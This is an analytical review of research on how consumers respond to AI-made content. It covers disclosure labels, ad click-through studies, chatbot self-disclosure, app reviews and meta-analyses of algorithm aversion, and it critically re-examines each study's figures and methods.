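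A smaller penalty would not have to mean that people had come to accept AI. Zhu and Molnar treat an uncertain reader's impression as a weighted average:

impression = (1 − p) × impression of a human writer + p × impression of an AI user

where p is the probability that AI wrote the message. Their results imply that people who had just heard about the possibility put p at about 19%. Suppose that one day everyone puts it at 60% without any prompting, and minds AI as much as ever. The impression of an unlabelled sender falls from 0.43 to about −0.41 (0.4 × 0.39 − 0.6 × 0.94). Disclosing AI then costs the sender only 0.53 points instead of 1.37, because most of the damage has already happened.

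Kirk and Givi's result could work this way too. According to the press release, participants who believed that AI writes most emotional marketing expressed disgust. If they felt disgust at every message, whatever its label, the gap between AI and human authors would shrink even though nobody liked AI more. To tell acceptance from suspicion, researchers would have to repeat the experiment over several years, with separate groups seeing an AI label, a human label or no label. Acceptance would raise ratings of work with an AI label, while suspicion would lower ratings of work with no label and make proof of a human author more valuable.

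## Behaviour outside the laboratory: advertisements, reviews and usage

In most label experiments, people react to an imagined message or give up a few cents. Advertisements on real websites show how people behave when they don't know that anyone is studying them. The usual measure is the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions (times an ad appears on a screen). If people dislike AI in advertising as much as they told Gallup and Gartner, they should click less on AI-made ads, at least when they know or suspect that AI made them.

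### Click rates for AI-made advertisements

Researchers at New York University and Emory University placed ads for beauty products on Google's display network, which puts banners on websites and in apps. Human experts designed some of the ads, AI altered some of those designs, and AI created other ads from scratch. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the ads AI created from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than the human ones, while the altered ads did no better than the human ones. The study also included a laboratory experiment, but the 19% comes from the live ads, according to the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025).

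*AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, by Dataïads, which sells ad-generation software, gives the underlying rates as 3.73% for the human ads and 4.44% for the AI-created ones. The test had 105,999 impressions across ten versions. If each version had the same number of impressions and each rate comes from one version, the 95% confidence interval for the AI ads' relative advantage is about 5% to 33%. The AI ads probably did better, but it isn't clear by how much.

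A far larger study found no advantage. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, analysed ads on Taboola, a company that places advertising on news sites such as NBC News. In July 2023, Taboola gave its advertisers a free tool that generates images from written descriptions. In the main comparison sample, ads with AI images had a click rate of 0.76%, about 17% higher than the 0.65% for ads with human-made images.

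That difference could arise even if the images had no effect on clicks. Suppose one campaign has a click rate of 1% and another 0.5%, whatever images they use. If the first campaign accounts for 60% of the impressions for AI images but only 30% of those for human-made images, the AI images will average 0.8% and the human-made ones 0.65%.

Exner and colleagues therefore compared "sibling ads", which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign. The groups contained almost four ads on average, about one of them with an AI image, although Taboola's announcement, as reported by PPC Land, describes matched pairs. Advertisers tend to keep successful ads running longer, so the researchers ignored all data from a group once any of its ads had stopped. This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers.

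Within these groups, AI images drew about 4% fewer clicks than human-made ones after adjustment for image and text features. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13% fewer to 6% more, so the two were roughly equal. For ads aimed at purchases, the share of clicks that led to a purchase did not differ clearly either.

The sibling design controls for differences between campaigns, but not for everything that random assignment would. Advertisers chose which AI images to run, and Taboola's algorithm may have shown the siblings to different people. Taboola also has an interest in the result and uses the study to promote the image tool through its Realize platform, although a biased study would be more likely to find a difference than equality. The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The ads ran between June and August 2023, not in 2025 as PPC Land reports, and the tool used Stable Diffusion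 2, an image model from 2022.

AI did best in a test where it could learn from viewers. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built a system that generated background images for an outdoor-activities company, predicted which would attract clicks, and improved its predictions using field results. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that the system's images averaged a click rate of 0.98% on Instagram, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. A second AI system, which aimed only for attractive images, reached 0.78%. Much of the first system's lead may therefore come from knowing what viewers click on, and a designer with the same information might have closed part of the gap.

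Eighteen months later, the researchers tested the system again without retraining it. Its images had a click rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. The lead had shrunk from about 51% to 4%. The system had not necessarily become worse, because the second test took place in a busy booking season and the human work was different.

### Images that look like AI

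None of the Taboola ads carried an AI label, but viewers could still have guessed that an image was AI-generated. To find out which images aroused suspicion, Exner and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,751 images on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The raters judged about a quarter of the human images to be likely or definitely AI-generated, and failed to recognise 59% of the AI images.

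| | Looked human-made, or raters were unsure | Looked AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These click rates are not adjusted for differences between campaigns. After adjustment, an AI image that looked definitely human-made drew about 33% more clicks than a human image that looked equally human (95% confidence interval 10% to 62%). An AI image that looked definitely AI-generated drew about 21% fewer clicks than a human image that looked equally artificial. Few images were at either extreme, and the average AI image was close to the point where AI and human images drew clicks at the same rate.

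PPC Land reports that ads perceived as AI-generated did worse whether people or AI had made them, and the raw click rates support this. After adjustment, however, looking like AI was clearly linked to fewer clicks only among images that really were AI-generated. This suggests that suspicion of AI doesn't fully explain why people avoid an ad, because if it did, human-made images that looked equally artificial should have lost as many clicks.

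A plausible explanation is that artificial-looking AI images have faults, such as garbled lettering, that put people off whether or not they think AI made the image. Exner and colleagues adjusted for measures of realism and aesthetics, but these can miss faults such as an extra finger. The raters were also looking for signs of AI, while someone reading the news may barely glance at an ad.

Newer image generators will probably make people less likely to suspect that an ad was made with AI. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, which covers a later version of the paper, reports that models from 2024 and 2025 produced more convincing images, though people still identified some as AI-generated.

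### Worse results for AI in a survey test

*AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026) reports the opposite result, based on a study of 3,000 American consumers. Adam Peruta and Carrie Riby of Syracuse University worked on the study with the research company Ipsos. They took ten video ads for brands such as Cheerios, Fiat and Visa, all from before 2021 to rule out the use of generative AI. They used Google's Gemini to infer a plausible brief for each ad and write a new concept and shot list from it, then OpenAI's Sora 2 to turn the shot list into a video. Nobody edited the videos, although some took several attempts to generate.

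Viewers saw the ads in Ipsos's testing tool, which imitates the distractions of ordinary viewing and predicts an ad's effect from people's answers. In Ipsos's *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026), the human ads scored 14% higher than the AI ads on predicted short-term sales and 17% higher on long-term brand strength. More people found the human ads entertaining (55% vs. 48% for the AI ads) and unique (52% vs. 47%).

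Most viewers could not tell which ads were AI-made, but the published figures differ on how many could. Ipsos reports that 25% of those who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) gives 13%, and reports that the same share suspected AI had made the human ads. If the Syracuse figures are right, viewers could not tell AI ads from human ones, and suspicion cannot explain the AI ads' lower scores.

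Ipsos also asked people to compare ads made with and without AI. Forty-six percent thought those made without AI were more emotionally engaging, while 18% chose those made with it. Since viewers didn't know which ads were which, this answer mostly reflects their general opinion of AI advertising. It is much more lopsided than the ratings they gave the ads themselves.

The clash with the click studies looks less serious once one compares what each of them tested.

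| Study | AI's part in the ad | Measure | AI compared with human ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Stern | A whole image | Clicks | Up to 19% more |
| Exner and colleagues | An image chosen by the advertiser | Clicks | No clear difference |
| INFORMS | A background image vetted by the company | Clicks | 51% more, later 4% more |
| Ipsos | The concept and the whole video, unedited | Sales predicted from a survey | Human ads 14% stronger |

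The task is probably the most important difference. A banner needs one attractive picture, while a video has to keep people watching and often tells a story. In the Ipsos study, AI did best with simple ads that presented a problem and a product that solved it, such as those for Febreze and Herbal Essences. It did poorly when the brief called for rebellious humour, as in the Fiat ad.

The human ads in the Ipsos study were also stronger. The brands could afford leading agencies, and their ads had already passed a company's selection process. On Taboola, small and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI images than large ones did, presumably because their own images were weaker. The Ipsos method may have further favoured the human ads. Gemini derived each brief from the finished human ad, so the ad was bound to fit the brief. Some viewers may also have remembered the human ads from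 television.

Clicks and predicted sales also measure different things. People can click on a strange picture without liking the brand, and a moving film can strengthen a brand even if nobody clicks on it. Peruta's title is broader than his evidence. Ten pairs of ads are a small sample however many people watch them, and nobody measured actual sales. Running the same ten pairs as live ads would show whether the disagreement comes from the measure or the type of ad.

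### What happens when customers are told

The NYU and Emory researchers also ran AI ads with a label disclosing the use of AI. NYU Stern reports that disclosure reduced click rates by 31.5%. If that reduction is relative to the same ads without a label, which drew 1.19 times as many clicks as human ads, a labelled AI ad would attract about 18% fewer clicks than a human ad (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82).

But the 31.5% drop in clicks for labelled AI ads is already measured against unlabelled human ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Dataïads reports matching click rates of 2.56% for labelled ads and 3.73% for human ads. A labelled AI ad therefore attracts about 0.69 times as many clicks as a human ad, not 0.82. The drop is 42% when compared with unlabelled ads that AI created from scratch, which had a rate of 4.44%. The labelled ads seem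 to have also included altered human designs, which did about as well as the originals when unlabelled. The label itself therefore probably reduced clicks by 31% to 42%.

This drop is some of the best evidence that people act on their dislike of AI in advertising. Readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment offered almost as much to finish a story when they knew AI had written it, but they were already halfway through, whereas someone who sees a labelled banner has put no time into it and can ignore it. Part of the drop could come from adding any text to a carefully composed picture. Testing a label such as "designed by our studio" would show how large that part is.

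Disclosure may have a much smaller effect if few people see it. Google is adding a "How this ad was made" section to an information panel that viewers can open from a menu or icon on the ad. Ipsos found that 79% of people think companies should have to disclose their use of AI. Such a panel would technically meet that demand, but most viewers would probably still not know whether an ad was made with AI.

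#### Crowdfunding

People risk money on the website Kickstarter by paying towards projects that don't exist yet. In August 2023, Kickstarter began to require creators to disclose how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, estimate that this requirement reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. These figures imply that the average backer also gave about a fifth less (0.602 / 0.761 ≈ 0.79).

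Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in AI projects with the change in other projects over the same period:

effect = (AI after − AI before) − (others after − others before)

If AI projects fell from $10,000 to $7,000 on average while others fell from $10,000 to $9,000, the estimated effect would be −$2,000. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit all projects equally, such as a weak economy, but not of changes that affected only AI projects. In Pew's polls, concern about AI rose sharply between December 2022 and August 2023, so backers might have turned against AI projects even without the new rule. Wang and Liang also identified AI projects by keywords, and creators who mentioned AI before the rule required it may differ from those who did so only because of the rule.

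Their results on wording help interpret label experiments. Projects lost more funding when AI had done more of the work, and less when the disclosure was detailed and seemed authentic. Very positive language increased the loss. In an online experiment, more detailed disclosure made people more willing to pledge. It also made the creator seem more competent, partly because people worried less about deceptive claims. This supports the idea that people assume the worst when a label is vague, as readers seem to have done with stories written "using an AI model".

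#### Chatbots that identify themselves

The best-known field experiment on disclosure is older than today's chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned a chatbot or a human to make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*). Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

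A chatbot that identified itself therefore sold at most about a fifth as much as a proficient worker, and about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced one (4 × 0.203). Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although it followed the same script whether or not it identified itself. Many people who receive an unwanted sales call may be looking for a reason to end it, and they need not worry about offending a machine. The size of this effect is therefore a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot they have contacted themselves.

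Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure did less damage. That is useful to a company but is weak evidence that customers accept chatbots, since they had heard most or all of the sales pitch before they found out. Customers with earlier experience of AI also reacted less badly, which is better evidence that the objection fades.

A newer experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a far smaller effect among 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese platform that matches them with freight. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the voice chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. The fall from 80% to 11% doesn't show growing acceptance, because the two experiments differ in what was at stake and what was measured. A driver who ignores the call may miss paid work, while a bank's customer loses little by hanging up, and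 responding to a call is a smaller step than buying something.

Disclosing the use of AI does not always reduce trust or engagement. Wang and Liang cite research on short-video platforms in which disclosure made users more willing to engage, particularly when they thought the AI was capable. They also cite a study of voice agents in which a cloned voice raised trust, and trust stayed higher after people learned that AI was involved.

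### What app reviewers praise and criticise

Companies use AI on people in ads and sales calls, whereas app reviews come from people who have chosen to use an AI product. Reviewers also write without being given a list of concerns to choose from. For *The AI Invisibility Effect*, Kraishan (2026) collected 1,484,633 reviews from January 2024 to January 2025, covering 422 mobile apps, 200 of which had AI features. Of the 176,658 reviews that mentioned AI, 32.1% expressed concerns, 45.3% described benefits and 29.0% did both.

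Ambivalent reviews clearly exist, but the study doesn't establish how common they are because its published figures are hard to reconcile. The three groups add up to 106.4%, so the 29.0% of reviews with both a benefit and a concern must also be counted in the other two groups. In that case, nine in ten reviews with a concern would also mention a benefit (29.0 / 32.1). Reviews with both averaged 3.31 stars and reviews with only a concern averaged 2.31, so the average for all reviews with a concern would be about 3.2. The published average is 2.31, the same as for reviews with only a concern. A separate analysis of tone in the same study classes only 16.3% of the AI reviews as mixed.

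Software sorted the reviews by searching for words and phrases from lists for eight concerns and eight benefits, giving phrases twice the weight of single words. This method can easily misclassify a review such as "no privacy problems so far". It is also partly circular, because "smart" and "intelligent" were among the most common words that marked a review as being about AI, and "Intelligent/Smart" was also one of the benefits. A review that called an app smart could have entered the sample and been counted as praise for AI because of the same word.

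| Concern | Share of reviews with a concern |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data | 34.8% |
| Accuracy and errors | 22.1% |
| Cost and subscriptions | 18.9% |
| Complexity | 11.3% |
| Technical performance | 8.7% |
| Ethics and bias | 3.1% |
| Dependency | 0.8% |
| Authenticity | 0.3% |

Privacy is the most common concern, but it appears in only about 11% of the reviews that mention AI (34.8% of 32.1%). Helpfulness is the most common benefit at 42.3%, followed by saving time at 28.7%. Autonomy has no category of its own. The closest is dependency, and a complaint that an app acts without asking could have been placed in almost any category or none.

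Roughly 170 reviews were counted under authenticity, but the true number may be higher. The concerns add up to exactly 100%, while the benefits add up to about 154%, so each review with a concern was apparently assigned only one. A reviewer who complained about both the price and fake-looking pictures may therefore count only under price.

Even with better coding, mentions of authenticity would probably be rare in app reviews, because the reviewers are the app's users, such as a salesman who has AI write his thank-you notes, rather than the customers who feel deceived by the notes. Kirk and Givi studied the people who receive such messages. Reviews can therefore show that users seldom complain about authenticity, but not that recipients don't mind.

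Only 23.7% of reviews of AI apps mention AI. Kraishan's main argument, based on this figure, is that people often fail to notice AI, which fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that readers rarely consider AI unless something prompts them. But a reviewer can know that an app uses AI and not mention it, so the figure doesn't show how many reviewers noticed.

The star ratings can't show whether AI makes apps more or less popular, because Kraishan's figures are inconsistent. He reports an average of 3.28 stars for AI apps and 3.87 for other apps. But in his breakdown by type of app, every group of AI apps averages at least 3.42 and every group of other apps at most 3.79. An overall average cannot lie outside the range of its groups' averages, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or come from a very different sample. When the groups in the breakdown are weighted by number of reviews, AI apps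 have the higher average, at about 3.7 stars compared with 3.3 for other apps.

### What clicks and usage records leave out

Unlike polls, usage records show which tasks people bring to AI without relying on their memory. PPC Land mentions an analysis of four million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which 5% of occupational tasks accounted for 59% of the interactions. The app reviews provide more indirect evidence about ChatGPT. One cluster, with a high average rating of 4.22 stars, was mostly about asking it questions and getting help. Both findings fit task dependence, since people seem to use chatbots heavily for some things and little for others. But a task can be missing from the records because the chatbot does it badly, because it never occurred to people to ask, or because they refuse to hand it over, as the woman did with her therapy journal.

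Click rates leave out even more people. At the rates on Taboola, 10,000 impressions lead to 76 clicks for AI ads and 65 for human-made ones, so more than 9,900 end without a click for both. Some people who ignored the AI ads may have hated them, but so few people click on any ad that their dislike would hardly affect the figures. People may also click out of curiosity or by accident.

Nobody told the viewers of unlabelled ads that AI was involved, so their clicks are not evidence of whether they would approve. High click rates for these ads are consistent with Gartner's finding that half of consumers prefer brands that avoid generative AI. To establish an attitude–behaviour gap, a study would have to find people who object to AI in advertising, show them clearly labelled AI ads, and record whether they click.

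Personalised ads raise a similar problem for privacy. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes an experiment by Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor with over 21,000 customers of an Indian online shop. Some received a WhatsApp video in which an AI-generated presenter spoke to them personally, using a script based on their past purchases. They clicked 6.5% more often than customers who received a generic video, and 9.4% more often than those who received a personalised image. But the shop already had their purchase history, so a customer who found the video creepy would have gained no privacy by refusing a good offer. Kumar and Kapoor also warn that some of the extra clicks may have come from novelty.

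Regular use has the same weakness when people have no good alternative, like the airline passengers whom an AI system rebooks without asking. Reviews and usage records also leave out people who never installed the app, including those who stayed away over privacy concerns. These records are therefore most informative when people can easily choose something else and know what they are choosing.

AI may influence even a free and informed choice more than the customer realises. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a large online shopping experiment in which chatbots tried to steer people towards promoted products. When people learned afterwards what the chatbot had done, they stood by their choices as often as people whom no chatbot had tried to persuade. Warning shoppers in advance and marking the products as "Sponsored" reduced the chatbot's success rate only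 from about 61% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shoppers may have been satisfied with what they picked. If autonomy is defined as the ability to decide without outside influence, they had still lost some of it, and neither their purchases nor their satisfaction would have revealed the loss.

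## What the meta-analyses find

Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion to algorithms, while those by Logg and colleagues found appreciation. A meta-analysis can show which response is more common by averaging the results of many experiments, and it can look for features that separate the positive results from the negative ones. Three large meta-analyses of responses to AI appeared in 2025. Two report a small average aversion, and the third focuses on when people show appreciation instead of aversion.

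### How researchers pool the experiments

Each experiment compares an AI with a human doing the same task. The researchers convert every comparison into Cohen's d and take a weighted average of the results, which they call effects. In the usual method, the weight of an effect is

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

The standard error (SE) measures how far chance is likely to have moved a result, and it is smaller in larger studies. The second term, τ² (tau squared), is the variance of the true effects across studies, or how much results would still differ if every study had an unlimited number of participants.

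Suppose a study of 400 people finds a d of −0.40 and a study of 100 people finds 0.10. Their standard errors are about 0.1 and 0.2. If both studies measure the same true effect, τ² is zero, the larger study gets four times the weight, and the average is −0.30. In research on AI, however, τ² is about 0.25, which makes the weights nearly equal and the average −0.16. When true effects vary this much, a large study estimates the effect for its own task precisely but is only slightly more informative than a small one about the average effect across tasks.

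One experiment can also contribute several effects, for example when the same people rate both their trust in an adviser and their wish to use it. These ratings are not independent, so the researchers use models that group related effects.

The average comes with two intervals. The confidence interval gives plausible values for the average itself. The prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study would probably fall:

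prediction interval ≈ average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. More studies can narrow the confidence interval almost to zero, but the prediction interval stays at least as wide as the spread of the true effects.

### A small average and a wide range

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), collected 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 participants. The output of their analysis, published online as *Descriptive Statistics*, gives an average d of −0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. To put this in plainer terms, one can calculate how often a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human:

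probability = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For a d of −0.21, the formula gives about 44%, where 50% would mean no difference. Most people would not notice a difference this small from their own experience.

The 95% prediction interval is far wider, from −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third of comparable studies would find a preference for AI, and more than a quarter would find an aversion stronger than −0.5. The average is therefore a poor guide to how customers will respond to a particular service.

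More than half of the variation is between effects from the same article. Differences between research teams, such as where they recruit people, can't explain that part. Researchers often vary the task or the description of the AI within an article, so the variation is consistent with attitudes depending on the task. Some of it must come from measuring different responses, though.

The average also depends on what researchers have chosen to study. Operations and management account for 38% of the effects, and entertainment and lifestyle for 18%. In 81% of the effects, AI was compared with a human expert. AI did worse than experts (−0.27) but no differently from non-experts (0.01). A chatbot may therefore look like a poor substitute for a doctor but a good one for a friend with no medical training.

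People's feelings about AI were more negative (−0.31 on average) than their judgements of it, such as how competent it seemed (−0.11). Responses that Zehnle and colleagues class as behavioural averaged −0.22.

Poor performance explains only part of the aversion. The effect was d = −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human and −0.23 where it performed equally well. Where the AI performed better, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero (d = −0.11), but that estimate is based on only 35 effects.

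### AI that advises and AI that acts

The average effect was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy but only −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, which is close enough to zero that there may be no aversion to it. About four in five effects concern extensive autonomy, so with an equal mix the overall average would have been closer to zero, at roughly −0.17.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, reached a similar result, with an overall average of −0.15 across 287 effects from 136 studies. People accepted AI that carries out actions with little or no human intervention less than AI that gives non-binding advice.

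Studies of AI that acts may differ in other ways from studies of AI that advises, so Li and colleagues also estimated a regression with 22 features of the AI, the task, the participants and the study. Each coefficient estimates how much d changes when a feature is present and the others stay the same.

| Feature | Change in d | Effects with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.475 | 21 |
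| Participants could earn an extra reward | 0.360 | 72 |
| AI handles many kinds of task | 0.278 | 37 |
| Task involves a moral judgement | −0.204 | 76 |
| Task involves sensitive personal data | −0.228 | 44 |
| AI acts instead of advising | −0.335 | 153 |
| AI looks or talks like a human | −0.376 | 18 |

The penalty for acting was about −0.17 before adjusting for the other features in the model and nearly twice as large afterwards, so those features do not explain it. Frank and Otterbring's randomised camera experiment is still better evidence of cause and effect, but the meta-analyses show that the pattern also occurs outside shopping.

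Li and colleagues write that advisory AI is 9.36% more likely to be accepted, which is easy to misread. The figure comes from the formula above, which turns a d of 0.335 into a probability of 59.36%. About 59% of the time, a random response to advisory AI would be more favourable than a random response to AI that acts, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The figure does not mean that 9.36% more customers would use the product.

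The coefficient for sensitive data may reflect something other than concern about privacy. Medical tasks are the main example of sensitive data in the coding scheme, and people may prefer a doctor because they want someone to consider their particular case. When Zou asked chatbot users about privacy, they were willing to pay most to keep other people from reading their conversations. If patients worried only about exposure, some might find a machine more discreet than a doctor. But a doctor is different from an unknown employee, and patients may trust a doctor's duty of confidentiality more than a company's promise.

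Some of the other coefficients are fragile. Before adjustment, the coefficient for humanlike AI was only −0.15 and not significant. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, humanlike AI did slightly better than other AI, but the difference was not significant. Their most negative result by type of AI was for robots, at −0.83, but it comes from only 13 effects. By contrast, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

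Explanations of how an AI works made no clear difference in either analysis, though very few studies included any. This fits Han and Ko's finding that explaining the output does little on its own. None of the three meta-analyses has a category for authenticity, so they cannot show how the objection to AI-written messages compares with the other two objections.

### Capability and personal treatment

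Qin and colleagues propose a capability–personalization framework, in which people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. In the meta-analysis, the average effect across cases where at least one condition failed was −0.50.

In the examples from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because they want the result to suit them personally, even though AI does both at least as well as humans. Running an experiment with human participants requires little personalization, but people do not think AI is good at it.

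Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much personal treatment the task required. The results below leave out eight extreme effects. The last column is calculated from the averages and their spread, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve.

| Coders' view of the task | Average d | 80% prediction interval | Studies that would favour AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 | 81% |
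| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 | 1% |
| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 | 18% |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 | 17% |

These two ratings predict the direction of the response much better than the overall average does. The 1% is probably too low, because that row comes from only 14 samples of participants, but the contrast between the first row and the other three is large. When Qin and colleagues divided the tasks at the median ratings instead, or dropped the weaker studies, the average in the first row was still between 0.20 and 0.25 and the other three averages were still negative.

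Failing both conditions was no worse than failing one, which supports the idea that each is required. If their effects added up, the third row would be by far the most negative.

Emotion does not seem to have the same effect. Among tasks where AI seemed more capable, the average was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for other tasks, and neither clearly differed from zero. People may therefore object more to getting standard treatment from AI than to AI handling emotional matters as such. This resembles the uniqueness neglect that Longoni and colleagues described in medicine.

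The framework also fits the case of the woman with the cancelled flight. A program can search hundreds of connections faster than she can, and finding the next seat home doesn't require knowing her well. Writing in a therapy journal is a much more personal task.

The main weakness is that coders, not participants, rated the tasks. A coder who would rather have a person diagnose her skin cancer may for that reason rate the task as needing personal treatment. The ratings would then partly reflect the preference they are supposed to explain. Experiments could avoid this by presenting the same task as routine to some people and as highly individual to others.

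Zehnle and colleagues partly test this, because some of the AI in their data signalled that it could recognise what is unique about each person. The average was −0.13 for this AI and −0.24 for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). In Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, Valenzuela said more confidently that any AI that signals this ability will get more positive responses.

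The framework also leaves out system autonomy. A computer can plainly do well at buying a camera when the price is lowest, and the task needs little personal treatment, yet Frank and Otterbring's participants preferred an assistant that only told them about the price. In the regression by Li and colleagues, systems that act are still judged less favorably after adjusting for capability. Adding a third condition, that the person keeps the final say, would probably improve the rule.

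### High stakes and embarrassment

When Zehnle and colleagues divided all the tasks by how much was at stake, responses to AI did not differ significantly between the two groups, which averaged −0.28 and −0.17. Valenzuela told Esade that responses are most negative in high-stakes domains such as transport, law and social welfare. The averages were −0.80 for transport, −0.45 for law and public safety and −0.40 for social welfare, though the transport figure comes from only seven effects. But healthcare, where the stakes are about as high, averaged −0.19, about the same as entertainment.

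Different kinds of risk may have opposite effects. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined experiments on customer service published up to November 2025. They report correlations, which can be converted into d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

After conversion, the automated agent's disadvantage in perceived competence was −0.11 for tasks where it might perform worse than the customer expected and −0.34 for other tasks. The disadvantage disappeared (0.05) where customers risked embarrassment or hurt self-esteem, presumably because a machine does not judge them. It grew to −0.92 when bystanders were present. Miederer and colleagues suggest that customers find it harder to deal with an unfamiliar machine while others watch, and blame the machine when the interaction goes badly.

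Customers might therefore accept a machine at an online pharmacy but not at the counter of the same pharmacy. This again compares different studies, though, and many of the settings with bystanders probably involved robots, which customers saw as less warm than other automated agents.

### Whether people's behaviour is more favourable than their attitudes

If people complain about AI but use it anyway, experiments should show less aversion in behaviour than in attitudes. The meta-analyses appear to have conflicting results on this.

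Li and colleagues report two results that seem to conflict. In their simple comparison, average acceptance did not differ significantly between attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17; p = 0.74). In the regression with all 22 features, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes (p < 0.001).

The adjustment for rewards probably explains much of the change. Participants who can earn money for accuracy accept AI more, and researchers usually offer such rewards when they measure choices. In the extreme case, all 72 effects with rewards would be behavioural and make up 45% of the behavioural effects. With a coefficient of 0.360, rewards would raise the behavioural average by about 0.16, enough to hide most of the gap found in the regression.

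Both comparisons can be correct. The simple one describes the experiments as researchers ran them, while the regression estimates how results for attitudes and behaviour would compare if the studies were otherwise alike. The regression is closer to the question of interest, but 61 articles are few for separating the effects of 22 features, several of which tend to occur together.

A larger problem is that Li and colleagues describe their result as being about actual behaviours, but their definition also includes what people say they intend to do. Another meta-analysis, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), separates intentions from behaviour. It covers 943 effects from customer service and related settings, published up to June 2023.

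| Meta-analysis | Response | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Attitudes | −0.12 |
| | Intentions and behaviour together | −0.17 |
| Zehnle and colleagues | All responses except measured behaviour | −0.23 |
| | Measured behaviour | −0.14 |
| Gelbrich and colleagues | Perceived warmth, competence and humanlikeness | −0.27 to −0.82 |
| | Intentions | −0.24 to −0.44 |
| | Behaviour | −0.03 to −0.08 |

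The figures for Gelbrich and colleagues are converted from correlations, and the ranges cover different kinds of perception, intention and behaviour. The figures for intentions are clearly negative and those for behaviour are close to zero, so counting intentions as behaviour could make the result for behaviour look more negative than it is.

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but still choose them, or buy from them, as if they were dealing with a human. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. For behaviour towards the company, such as buying, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.18, which includes an aversion as large as the overall average that Zehnle and colleagues found.

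Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. The pooled evidence therefore does not establish that people behave more favourably towards AI than they talk about it. None of these comparisons meets the definition of an attitude–behaviour gap, because the attitudes and the behaviour mostly come from different people.

The path model by Miederer and colleagues offers one explanation of how customers might dislike an automated agent and still use it. Customers saw the agent as less humanlike, warm and competent than a human, and these perceptions lowered their assessment of it by 0.38 standard units. But a direct path raised the assessment by 0.20, leaving a total effect of −0.18. Something other than the three perceptions seems to improve customers' assessment of the agent, and speed or convenience is an obvious candidate.

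The sizes of the two routes are uncertain. The link between humanlikeness and people's assessment of the agent, which produces most of the negative route, is based on three correlations with 306 participants in total. Adjusting for humanlikeness also amounts to asking how customers would rate a machine if it seemed exactly as human as a person, which is an odd question. Even a precise path model of averages could not show whether the same customer feels both the attraction and the dislike.

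### Whether realistic studies find less aversion

The abstract of *Not all AI is created equal* describes resistance to AI as "often an artifact of how researchers study it" and reports smaller effects in studies that more closely resemble real life (those with greater ecological validity). The front page of the project's website, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, repeats the claim.

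The analysis output on the same website gives it little support. Four features make a study more realistic.

| Feature | Average d with it | Average d without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes place in the field | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Participants' choices have real consequences for them | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Measures behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Shows more than text | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

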